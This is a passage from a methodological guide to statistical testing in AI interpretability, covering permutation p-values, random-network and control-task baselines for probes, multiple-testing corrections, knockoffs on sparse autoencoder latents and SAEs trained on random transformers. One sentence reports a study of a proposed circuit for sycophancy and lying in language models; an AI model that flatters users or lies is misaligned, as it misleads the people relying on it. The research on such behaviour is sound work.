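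The remedy is to draw many null results and find where the real one ranks among them. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the real score and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores from $B$ null models. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Suppose a probe on layer 8 classifies 82% of held-out film reviews correctly. The researcher repeats the analysis on 99 networks with random weights, and three of the resulting probes reach 82% or more. The p-value is $(1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$. If none had reached 82%, it would be 0.01.

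The added 1 counts the real result. If the null hypothesis is true, the real network is one more draw from the same distribution, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. With no ties, it therefore has exactly a 4% chance of being in the top four of 100. Without the added 1, the formula would give 3/99, or 0.03, for a result that chance produces 4% of the time. For shuffled labels, the added 1 can also be explained by the fact that the original order is one of the possible orders and so belongs in the count. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes this argument precise.

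Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate the error caused by leaving the observed result out of the counts used to compute a p-value. With 20 null results, a test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. With 1,000 null results, the error is tiny for a single test but serious in a search. If 30,000 genes with no effect were each tested with 1,000 permutations, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple tests. A search through 30,000 SAE latents would have the same problem.

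The smallest possible p-value from $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$. Sun and Kazakov report $p < 10^{-4}$ because none of their 500 shuffles matched the real score, but 500 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/501, or about 0.002. A value below $10^{-4}$ would take at least 10,000. This doesn't change their conclusion, because even the best shuffle scored far below the real score. A small $B$ makes the test coarse but not invalid. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* notes that choosing $B$ as 19, 99 or 999 makes the false positive rate exactly 5%.

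### Three experiments with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

For sentiment, the study took 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations at every layer of BERT, an early language model. A linear probe used these averages to predict whether the sentence was positive, with ten-fold cross-validation. The study repeated this procedure on 100 copies of BERT with fully random weights. Probes on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer. But their results were not distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the copies.

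For parts of speech, the probes labelled individual words in 500 sentences, again with ten-fold cross-validation and 100 random copies of BERT for comparison. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only probes on those layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies, and the gap was much smaller than their lead over a baseline that always chose the most common label.

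For geography, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on the places' names. This time the 100 null networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains, of about 0.45. After all the random blocks, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. In the late layers, the trained network's $R^2$ was about 25 standard deviations above that of the null networks.

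That last number is large mainly because the random networks shared their embeddings, so their scores varied little and even a slight improvement amounts to many standard deviations. Random blocks are also easy to beat here, because they make coordinates harder to read than they were in the embeddings. A layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would beat the random blocks and still be worse than no blocks at all. To show that the trained blocks add geographical information in readable form, a researcher should compare their $R^2$ with the 0.45 obtained from the embeddings alone.

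### How strong is this test?

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so no layer could pass. The middle layers in the part-of-speech experiment can therefore only have passed an uncorrected threshold. Reaching 0.0042 takes 239 random networks. An option that takes less compute is to record the best layer's lead in each random network and compare the lead of the trained network's best layer with those, which gives one p-value for the whole network. The correction doesn't affect the sentiment result, because a stricter threshold can't turn a failure to reject into a rejection.

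The p-value also covers only one source of chance. The null distribution measures how much scores vary across random networks on the same sentences, not how much they would vary across different samples of sentences. Suppose the trained network scores 76% on 1,000 sentences, and the random networks average 74% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The trained network is four standard deviations ahead. But suppose its probe and a typical random network's probe differ on 20% of the sentences, with one right and the other wrong. Over repeated samples of sentences, the standard error of the two-point gap is then about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. The random networks can have similar scores because they all preserve much the same information about words, so a small spread among them doesn't make the gap reliable. To cover both sources, the researcher can also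 bootstrap the sentences and report an interval for the gap.

A probe can also score higher on a trained network than on random ones just because the trained network's activations are on a larger scale, which weakens the effect of a fixed L2 penalty. Putting all activations on the same scale before fitting removes that advantage.

The amount of training data also affects the comparison between trained and random networks. In the sentiment experiment, each probe had 900 training sentences and 768 activations per sentence, a $p/n$ of 0.85. The resulting overfitting may hide a real difference between the networks. But more data doesn't necessarily widen the gap. Hewitt and Liang cite a study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks nearly matched trained ones on parts of speech and fell clearly behind only when the probe had fewer examples. With many examples, a probe can learn each word's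 usual label separately, without relying on anything the network learned in training. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* also cut its labels to a tenth, and the advantage of pretraining grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Since the effect can go either way, it is best to compare the networks at several training sizes.

### Failing to beat a random network

In the sentiment experiment, both the trained BERT and the random network contain information about sentiment. Words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" are in the text, and random layers preserve enough information about which words are present for a probe to learn from them. The experiment didn't detect that training made sentiment any easier for a linear probe to read from averaged activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech and says the quantity of interest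 is how much the trained network improves on the random one.

The result also doesn't show that training had no relevant effect. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules on a set of 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and for every other property the untrained network was at most 0.036 behind. Yet only the trained network can generate promising molecules that chemists could make, so training changed something that these probes were not sensitive to. The study concludes that nobody should use them as evidence of learned chemistry.

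A more sensitive experiment would probe for something that is hard to infer from the words alone. Jiang did this with small networks that read sequences of brackets. The probe had to identify which of two types the innermost open bracket was, at positions where that bracket had appeared at least eight tokens earlier. The current token was useless for this (49.6% accuracy), but counts of the brackets so far gave 75.5%. Jiang therefore built a test set in which the counts and the last four tokens were matched across the two answers, so that a classifier using them would score exactly 50%. At the third of four layers, the probe was right 96.1% of the time on Transformers trained to predict the bracket type, and 54.3% on those trained to predict only nesting depth.

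The networks trained on nesting depth are a much stricter null model than random ones. They have the same architecture and were trained on the same inputs for a related task, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training target. Such comparisons don't always give as clear a result. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues in which networks were trained on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn the property from their activations.

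### Control tasks and selectivity

Comparing a trained network with a random one tests what the network's training contributed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead addresses the possibility that the probe itself learned the task from its training examples, using the activations for little more than identifying each word.

Their control task for part-of-speech tagging, which Voita and Titov also used in their ELMo experiment, randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, in roughly the proportions of the real tags. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb. No network could have learned these tags in its own training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training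 data, plus correct guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
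| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes scored within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored nearly as high on random tags, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Making the probes smaller barely lowered their accuracy on real tags and raised selectivity considerably. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

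Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. On the real tags, a linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word embeddings. The second layer hardly seems better than the untrained network by accuracy, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must be using something else.

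Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that selectivity then depends on the activations as well as the probe. If accuracy on random tags depended only on the probe's capacity to memorise, it should be about the same whatever network the probe reads. In their tests on GPT-2, a probe with hidden layers scored 69.6% on random tags with the trained network and 45.7% with a randomly initialised one. A linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8% respectively.

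The two kinds of control can rank methods differently. Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate probe, training a prefix to the input that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. By selectivity this was the worst of the three methods, at 19.8 compared with 24.4 and 40.8. But on the random network it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), whereas the probe with hidden layers reached 47.9%. By that control the prefix was the best method, because it learned least on its own. The objection to selectivity seems right, because a low score can mean either that the probe memorises easily or that words are easy to tell apart in the activations, and the score alone doesn't show which. Selectivity is most informative when a researcher compares similar probes on the same layer.

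Belinkov writes that Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the activations with a deliberately degraded version of them, but that researchers later found this almost equivalent to control tasks in theory and practice.

### Controls for position and sequence

Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A film review occurs only once, so giving each review a fixed random label is the same as shuffling the labels, and a probe can't apply what it memorised to new reviews. The researcher has to work out what else the probe could exploit, which in several studies from 2026 was position, and design a control that preserves it.

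*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched activations from a model's written-out reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict which patches would lead to the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This kept each position's success rate, so a probe could predict the shuffled labels only as well as position allowed. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. An ordinary shuffle would also have broken the link between labels and position, so the probes' lead over it would have included any advantage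 from detecting position.

Jiang's networks have a label at every token, such as the current nesting depth. Shuffling individual labels would create impossible sequences in which the depth jumps from one to nine. Jiang instead swapped whole label sequences between inputs, which kept each sequence intact but paired it with the wrong brackets. There are 11 possible depths, so random guessing would be right 9% of the time. But depth depends on position, because a sequence starts shallow, and the best guess for each position is right 24.2% of the time. The control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%. The real probes reached 100%, so the choice of null makes no practical difference here, but a probe that scored 24% would have looked far better than chance against a 9% baseline.

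### When the surface baseline misleads

Subtracting a surface-feature classifier's score from a probe's can give badly wrong results, even though such a classifier seems the most straightforward null model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studied probes designed to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe learns to separate the suspect questions from fresh ones, and any accuracy beyond that of a surface classifier counts as a sign of memorisation.

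Braun simulated activations with 96 dimensions and no memorisation, so every detection was a false alarm. When the surface classifier also had 96 features, the best layer's lead over it was significant in 3% of simulations. With 400 features the rate was 53%, and with 1,200 it was 99%. The extra features made the classifier worse, because it had to estimate more weights from the same number of questions. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 61% and then 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison. A researcher who adds thousands of word-fragment counts to be thorough can therefore end up with a baseline that is easier to beat. Sun and Kazakov's comparison, if anything, puts the activations at a disadvantage, because their five position features are much easier to fit than 10,240 activations.

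It helps to give the two classifiers similar numbers of inputs, or to try surface classifiers of several sizes and use the best. Braun addresses the problem by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, because the surface score is the same for every layer and cancels out. But surface differences between the questions can become easier or harder to read with depth, so Braun uses two halves of the fresh questions, which the model can't have memorised, to estimate this effect and subtract it.

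The null model also has to repeat the probe's training. In the same simulations, redrawing the test questions while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of cases at the 5% level. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe each time gave false alarms in 2.0% to 2.5% of cases.

On real networks, Braun found that the estimated pattern varied a lot with how the fresh questions were divided, with a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the permutation null. One audit's p-value was 0.0075 when Braun treated the baseline as known, but it rose to 0.0745 when he added the baseline's uncertainty to the null distribution.

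## Correcting for a search over many features

The film-review latent's p-value of 0.0045 would be good evidence if it were the only latent the researcher had tested. Suppose instead that the researcher tested all of the SAE's 32,768 latents on the same 200 reviews. If none of them were related to sentiment, about 1,638 (5%) would still have p-values below 0.05, and about 147 would have p-values of 0.0045 or less.

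The best of these noise latents would correlate more strongly with the label than the running example, whose correlation is only 0.2. With 200 reviews, the correlation between an unrelated latent and the label has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. The largest of 32,768 independent draws lies a little over four standard deviations from zero, at a correlation of about 0.3. Such a latent might fire on 65 of the 100 positive reviews and 35 of the 100 negative ones, and a researcher who read the reviews it fired on could easily name it "positive sentiment".

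### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole search. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 0.05 level, which produce three false positives on average if every null hypothesis is true. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%.

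The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by running each of $m$ tests at level $\alpha/m$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most $\alpha$, however the tests are related. For 32,768 latents and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is about 0.0000015. With 100 reviews per class, a latent would need a gap of about 34 percentage points to pass.

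Meeting the Bonferroni cut-off takes only a modest amount of extra data. Suppose a latent's true firing rates are 60% in one class of reviews and 40% in the other. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 95 reviews per class in a single test and about 383 per class with the Bonferroni cut-off. Four times as many reviews are enough for a search 32,768 times as large, because chance differences become rare very quickly as they get larger. When labelled text is cheap, collecting more of it is often better than looking for a more lenient correction.

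A researcher can also make the search smaller. With 100 reviews per class, a latent that fires on fewer than 19 reviews can't pass the Bonferroni cut-off even if all of them are positive. The researcher can drop such latents before testing and divide the significance level by the number that remain. This doesn't bias the tests as long as the rule for dropping latents uses only how often they fire, not the labels.

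In exploratory work, a few false positives in a long list may be acceptable. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported,

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of findings reported and $V$ the number of those that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and reports the findings with the $k$ smallest p-values.

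Here are both corrections for six tests at the 0.05 level:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni keeps two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps every finding up to the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, so it would still keep all five if the third p-value were 0.026, just above the cut-off for that rank.

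The cut-offs come from estimating how many of the reported latents are due to noise. If a researcher reports every latent with a p-value of at most $t$, noise contributes at most about $mt$ of them. If the list has $R$ latents, the false share is at most about $mt/R$, which is no more than $\alpha$ when $t$ is at most $\alpha R/m$. For example, if 400 of the 32,768 latents have p-values of 0.0006 or less, noise would account for at most about 20 of them, or 5%. Bonferroni would leave out any latent with a p-value of 0.0006.

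The 5% is an average over many datasets. In a single dataset with five findings, the share of false findings is either zero or at least 20%. If no latent is related to sentiment, every reported latent is a false finding, so to keep the average at 5%, the procedure must report nothing in 95% of such datasets.

Correction sometimes changes little. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested a proposed circuit for sycophancy and lying in six models, using three kinds of intervention on each, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all 18 tests. Fourteen passed. The other four had adjusted p-values between 0.42 and 1.0, so they would have failed even without correction, and two of them came from a model whose baseline score was at its ceiling. In the intensive-care study mentioned earlier, noise could account for only about 6% of the latents that passed, so most of the associations would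 probably remain significant after correction.

### Correlated latents

SAE latents are often correlated, for example because several respond to the same words. Bonferroni is still valid then, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the 32,768 latents consisted of 1,000 groups of identical copies, the search would involve only 1,000 different tests.

Correlation between p-values can break the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, which is proven only for independent p-values and a certain kind of positive dependence. For twenty years, statisticians widely believed that it also held for two-sided tests on correlated Gaussian data. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In that counterexample, the FDR at the 1% level is above 1.04%. Lei (2026) shows in *How Much Can Gaussian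 Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the FDR can reach at least 6.3% at the 5% level and 12.1% at the 10% level. Dividing the level by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ restores the guarantee for any dependence. For 32,768 latents that sum is about 11, so the level becomes about 11 times stricter, which is a large correction for such a small excess.

Correlation between tests affects how much the share of false findings varies between datasets more than it affects the average share. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, of which 1,000 had a real effect, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at the 10% level. With independent tests, the false share averaged 9% and had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point between datasets. With typical correlations of 0.1, the average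 was still 9%, but the standard deviation was about 5 points. A researcher with one dataset could therefore easily have a list with 4% or 14% false findings, and could not tell which from the list.

A permutation test accounts for correlation between latents without a formula for it. For each of 999 random shuffles of the labels, the researcher recomputes the test statistic for every latent and records the largest. The cut-off for the real search is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how the latents relate to each other, so if many of them are near-copies, the maxima are smaller than they would be for independent latents, and the cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's.

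### A search through a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a deliberately uncorrected search as a counterpart to the salmon scan. It gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer to its principal components. It then calculated the correlation between each component in each layer and the sentiment label, and coloured the corresponding cell of a map if the p-value was below 0.05. Some cells were coloured, although the network had learned nothing.

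With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.113 is enough to colour a cell, and it explains about 1.3% of the variation in the labels. According to the study, these weak correlations should disappear under either Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. That is probably right for 300 sentences, but correction won't always remove the correlations found in a random network. Random layers preserve information about words, so some of the correlations may be real, and with enough sentences those would remain significant after any correction.

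### How knockoffs work

The tests so far examine one latent at a time. A latent that adds no information will pass such a test if it fires alongside a useful one. Some latents that matter will fail it. Suppose two latents each fire on half the reviews, independently of each other, and a review is positive exactly when only one of them fires. Neither latent is correlated with the label, but together they determine it.

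*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines a null variable as one that is independent of the label once all the other variables are known. Ordinary logistic regression tests this poorly when there are many inputs, because its p-values become unreliable. The paper's method, Model-X knockoffs, doesn't need p-values. It creates an artificial counterpart for each variable and checks which of the two is more useful for predicting the label.

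First, the researcher generates a knockoff copy $\tilde X_j$ of every latent $X_j$ without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all originals and copies unchanged. Shuffling each latent's values across reviews would not meet this condition, because the shuffled copies would lose the originals' correlations with other latents. A null latent that often fires alongside a useful one would then score higher than its shuffled copy just because of that correlation.

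Next, the researcher fits one model to the originals and copies together, such as a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, and compares the sizes of their weights:

$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A large positive $W_j$ is evidence that latent $j$ matters. If the latent is null, it is statistically interchangeable with its copy, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.

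That symmetry provides the threshold. About as many null latents should have $W_j$ above $t$ as below $-t$, so the number of latents below $-t$ gives an estimate of the false positives above $t$. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents whose statistic is at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number whose statistic is $-t$ or lower. For a target FDR of $q$, the threshold is the smallest positive $t$ at which

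$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q,$$

and the researcher selects every latent whose statistic reaches it.

If 50 latents have $W_j$ of at least 0.2 and four have $W_j$ of −0.2 or less, the ratio is $(1 + 4)/50 = 0.1$, which just meets the target $q = 0.1$. At this target the method selects either no latents or at least ten, because the ratio is always at least one over the number selected.

Candès and colleagues prove that this controls the FDR for any number of variables, any sample size and any relation between the variables and the label, provided the researcher knows the joint distribution of the variables.

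### Knockoffs on SAE latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of labelled film-review sentences, and an SAE with 32,768 latents on one of the model's middle layers. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated a Gaussian copy of each, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 inputs. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. By the formula above, at most 11 latents had a statistic of −0.158 or less.

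Keeping the most active latents did not bias the result, since that choice did not use the labels. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment, that the rest are noise or spurious, and that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. Even if every assumption held, the last claim would be too strong, because 10% is a bound on the average share of false discoveries over repeated datasets, not on the share in this one.

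The most serious problem is that the Gaussian copies can match the latents' averages and covariances but otherwise have a very different distribution. The latent with the third-highest statistic was zero on 94.8% of the sentences, while a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative.

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the FDR can exceed its target by more when the estimated distribution of each variable given the others has more error. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the actual excess may be much smaller. In simulations, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, found that copies matching only averages and covariances kept the FDR under control for mixtures of Gaussians and for variables imitating genetic data. The same kind of copies clearly failed for heavy-tailed variables and for sparse data, where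 each example had a random 30 of 100 variables set to the same non-zero value and the rest set to zero. SAE latents are also mostly zero, although the active ones don't all share a value.

*Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025), by contrast, proves that Gaussian copies are good enough for some non-Gaussian data as the sample grows. For one heavy-tailed family, however, its conditions require the number of variables to be much smaller than the square root of the number of observations. Enkhbayar's study would not meet this requirement, since it had 512 latents and 4,096 observations, and the square root of 4,096 is 64.

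A simulation could show whether the copies were good enough. Romano and colleagues describe one that keeps the real variables and generates artificial labels from a few of them. The researcher then knows which variables are null and can count the false selections over many runs of the whole procedure. Enkhbayar does not report this check, so it is an untested assumption that the procedure meets its 10% target for these latents.

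The method also doesn't support the claim that the other 383 latents are noise. Knockoffs limit false selections, but not how many real effects are missed. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both can count as null. The knockoff copies may also resemble the original latents too closely for the originals to outscore them. Candès and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the construction Enkhbayar used tends to have very low power with many variables.

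Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative statistics as actively misleading patterns. But if the method works as intended, half of the non-zero statistics for null latents should be negative by chance, and the threshold formula relies on this.

As further support, Enkhbayar reports that the average statistic of the selected latents was 5.40 times the average size of the others, and that the standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's $d$) was 1.79. Enkhbayar formed the groups by sorting on this same statistic, so a gap was inevitable. Selecting the top 129 of 512 random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero gives an expected ratio of about 2.0 and an expected $d$ of about 2.7, which is larger than Enkhbayar's. The ratio of 5.40 is higher than expected from normally distributed noise, but it depends on the shape of the distribution and is weak evidence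 of how many of the selected latents are real.

The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to fit it. The paper also describes the classifier's inputs inconsistently, as the selected latents alone in a figure caption but as all 512 latents and their copies in the text. The number of inputs matters because an unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 noise inputs would match coin-flip labels on about 72% of 4,096 sentences, compared with about 57% for 129 inputs. Enkhbayar's penalty would lower these figures by an unknown amount. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided the problem.

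The study still addresses a gap, since few searches through SAE latents control the error rate at all. Its 129 latents are reasonable candidates for a test on new data. Repeating the procedure with different random seeds would also help, because the copies are random and Enkhbayar used only one seed. A latent that passes with nearly every set of copies is a better candidate than one that passes with a single set.

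### Selecting and estimating on the same data

Even a well-corrected search gives misleading effect sizes. Suppose a latent fires on 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. With 100 reviews per class, the estimate of this 10-point gap has a standard error of 7 points, so it must reach about 14 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore too large, and these estimates average about 18 points, nearly twice the true gap.

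The stricter Bonferroni threshold makes a reported latent less likely to be pure noise, but it increases the exaggeration for weak latents that pass. The same latent would need an estimated gap of about 34 points to pass, more than three times the true gap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a well-known case from neuroscience in which such circular analyses produced implausibly large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

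Sample splitting removes the bias. A noise latent that fired on 65 positive and 35 negative reviews in the search data should fire about equally often on positive and negative reviews in the held-out data.

The second test also needs much less correction. If the researcher tests the ten best latents from the search on 200 new reviews, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/10, or 0.005. The running example's p-value of 0.0045 would pass if it came from the new reviews. In the original search, 147 noise latents would have had p-values at least that low.

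In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts from eleven tasks to choose latents, applying Benjamini–Hochberg within each task, and measured the effects of interventions on 1,755 other prompts. Correcting within each task is reasonable if each task's list is read separately, but it doesn't guarantee the same false discovery rate in the combined list, since any latent reported for a task where none matters is a false discovery.

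Splitting the data leaves less of it for the search, which may then miss weak latents. The two parts must also be independent, so all reviews of a film belong in the same part. The second part can be used only once. If the researcher sees a disappointing result, adjusts the firing threshold and tests again on the same reviews, those reviews have become part of the search.

### Searches that nobody reports

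The number of latents is easy to count, but other searches often go unreported. A researcher might look at 12 layers, try four firing thresholds and word the prompt in three ways, which makes 144 analyses of a single latent. If the latent is unrelated to the label, an average of about seven analyses will have p-values below 0.05. Many of the analyses will be nearly the same, so they amount to fewer than 144 independent attempts, but even 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

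The choice of metric adds to this problem. A probe may beat its baseline on AUC but not on accuracy, and a researcher who has seen both results may sincerely come to believe that AUC was the right metric all along. The problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if different data would have led them to choose a different analysis.

When a program makes all the choices, the researcher can include them in a permutation test. For each shuffle of the labels, the program repeats the entire search over layers, thresholds and prompts and records the best result. The researcher then compares the best result from the real labels with the best results from the shuffled ones. Choices that a person made after looking at plots can't go into the program, so the test doesn't cover them.

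Preregistration fixes those choices in advance. For the film-review latent, a useful plan would name the model, layer and latent, the rule for deciding when the latent fires, the source and number of reviews, the test, and the size of gap that would count as a success. Some journals go further with registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before anyone has the results. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they report those analyses separately from the planned one.

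A registered plan protects less when the data already exist, because a researcher can download Pythia-70M and SST-2 and try a hundred analyses before registering one, and the registration's timestamp would not show this. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can often easily collect or write new inputs after registering the plan and run the same network on them.

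## Testing whether a sparse autoencoder's features beat random ones

A latent's link to sentiment can remain significant after a strict correction for searching over many latents, yet reflect only the words in the text. Even a random network's activations preserve information about those words. Researchers often make the larger claim that an SAE's whole dictionary of latents describes the network's computation. To test that claim, they need to compare the SAE with one trained on a random network, or with one that is itself partly random.

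### Four ways to score an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For activations $x$, the encoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each latent, and the decoder adds up one direction $d_j$ per latent:

$$z_j = f(e_j\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + c.$$

The encoder direction $e_j$ determines when latent $j$ fires, and the function $f$ sets most strengths to zero.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. The simplest is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction $\hat x$ reproduces. For an automated interpretability score, one language model describes a latent based on texts where the latent fires strongly, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. Sparse probing picks the latent or few latents that best separate, say, French text from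 other text, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only those latents.

The fourth score measures causal editing. In the RAVEL benchmark, a researcher replaces some latent values at the word "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often edits change the intended fact and how often they preserve the other.

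### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
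- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model's own initial weights, from before training;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred.

For each SAE, they scored 100 randomly chosen latents. They gave a language model each latent's description and texts with some tokens marked, and the model judged whether the latent had fired on those tokens.

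The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained network than to the control, and their explained variance was broadly similar to the trained network's. A second interpretability test, on whole texts rather than tokens, gave much the same result. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew.

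One measure did separate trained from random networks. If $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of a latent's total activation on its strongest examples, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t$$

is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

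The control's latents also had high entropy, but they fired on all sorts of tokens in no pattern that a description could capture, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained Pythia-6.9b differed in that some latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Averaging over all latents hides this difference. A better statistic might be the share of latents that pass preset thresholds for both entropy and description accuracy.

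### Why a random network has readable latents

Text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a network represents it by the same embedding each time. Suppose the inputs are sums of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

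The directions have changed, but the sparse pattern $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still find it. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that sparse structure can survive a random network with such steps. Their random networks also made Gaussian noise look sparser. Sparsity alone is not enough to make latents readable, though. The control suggests that each token must also have the same embedding every time it appears.

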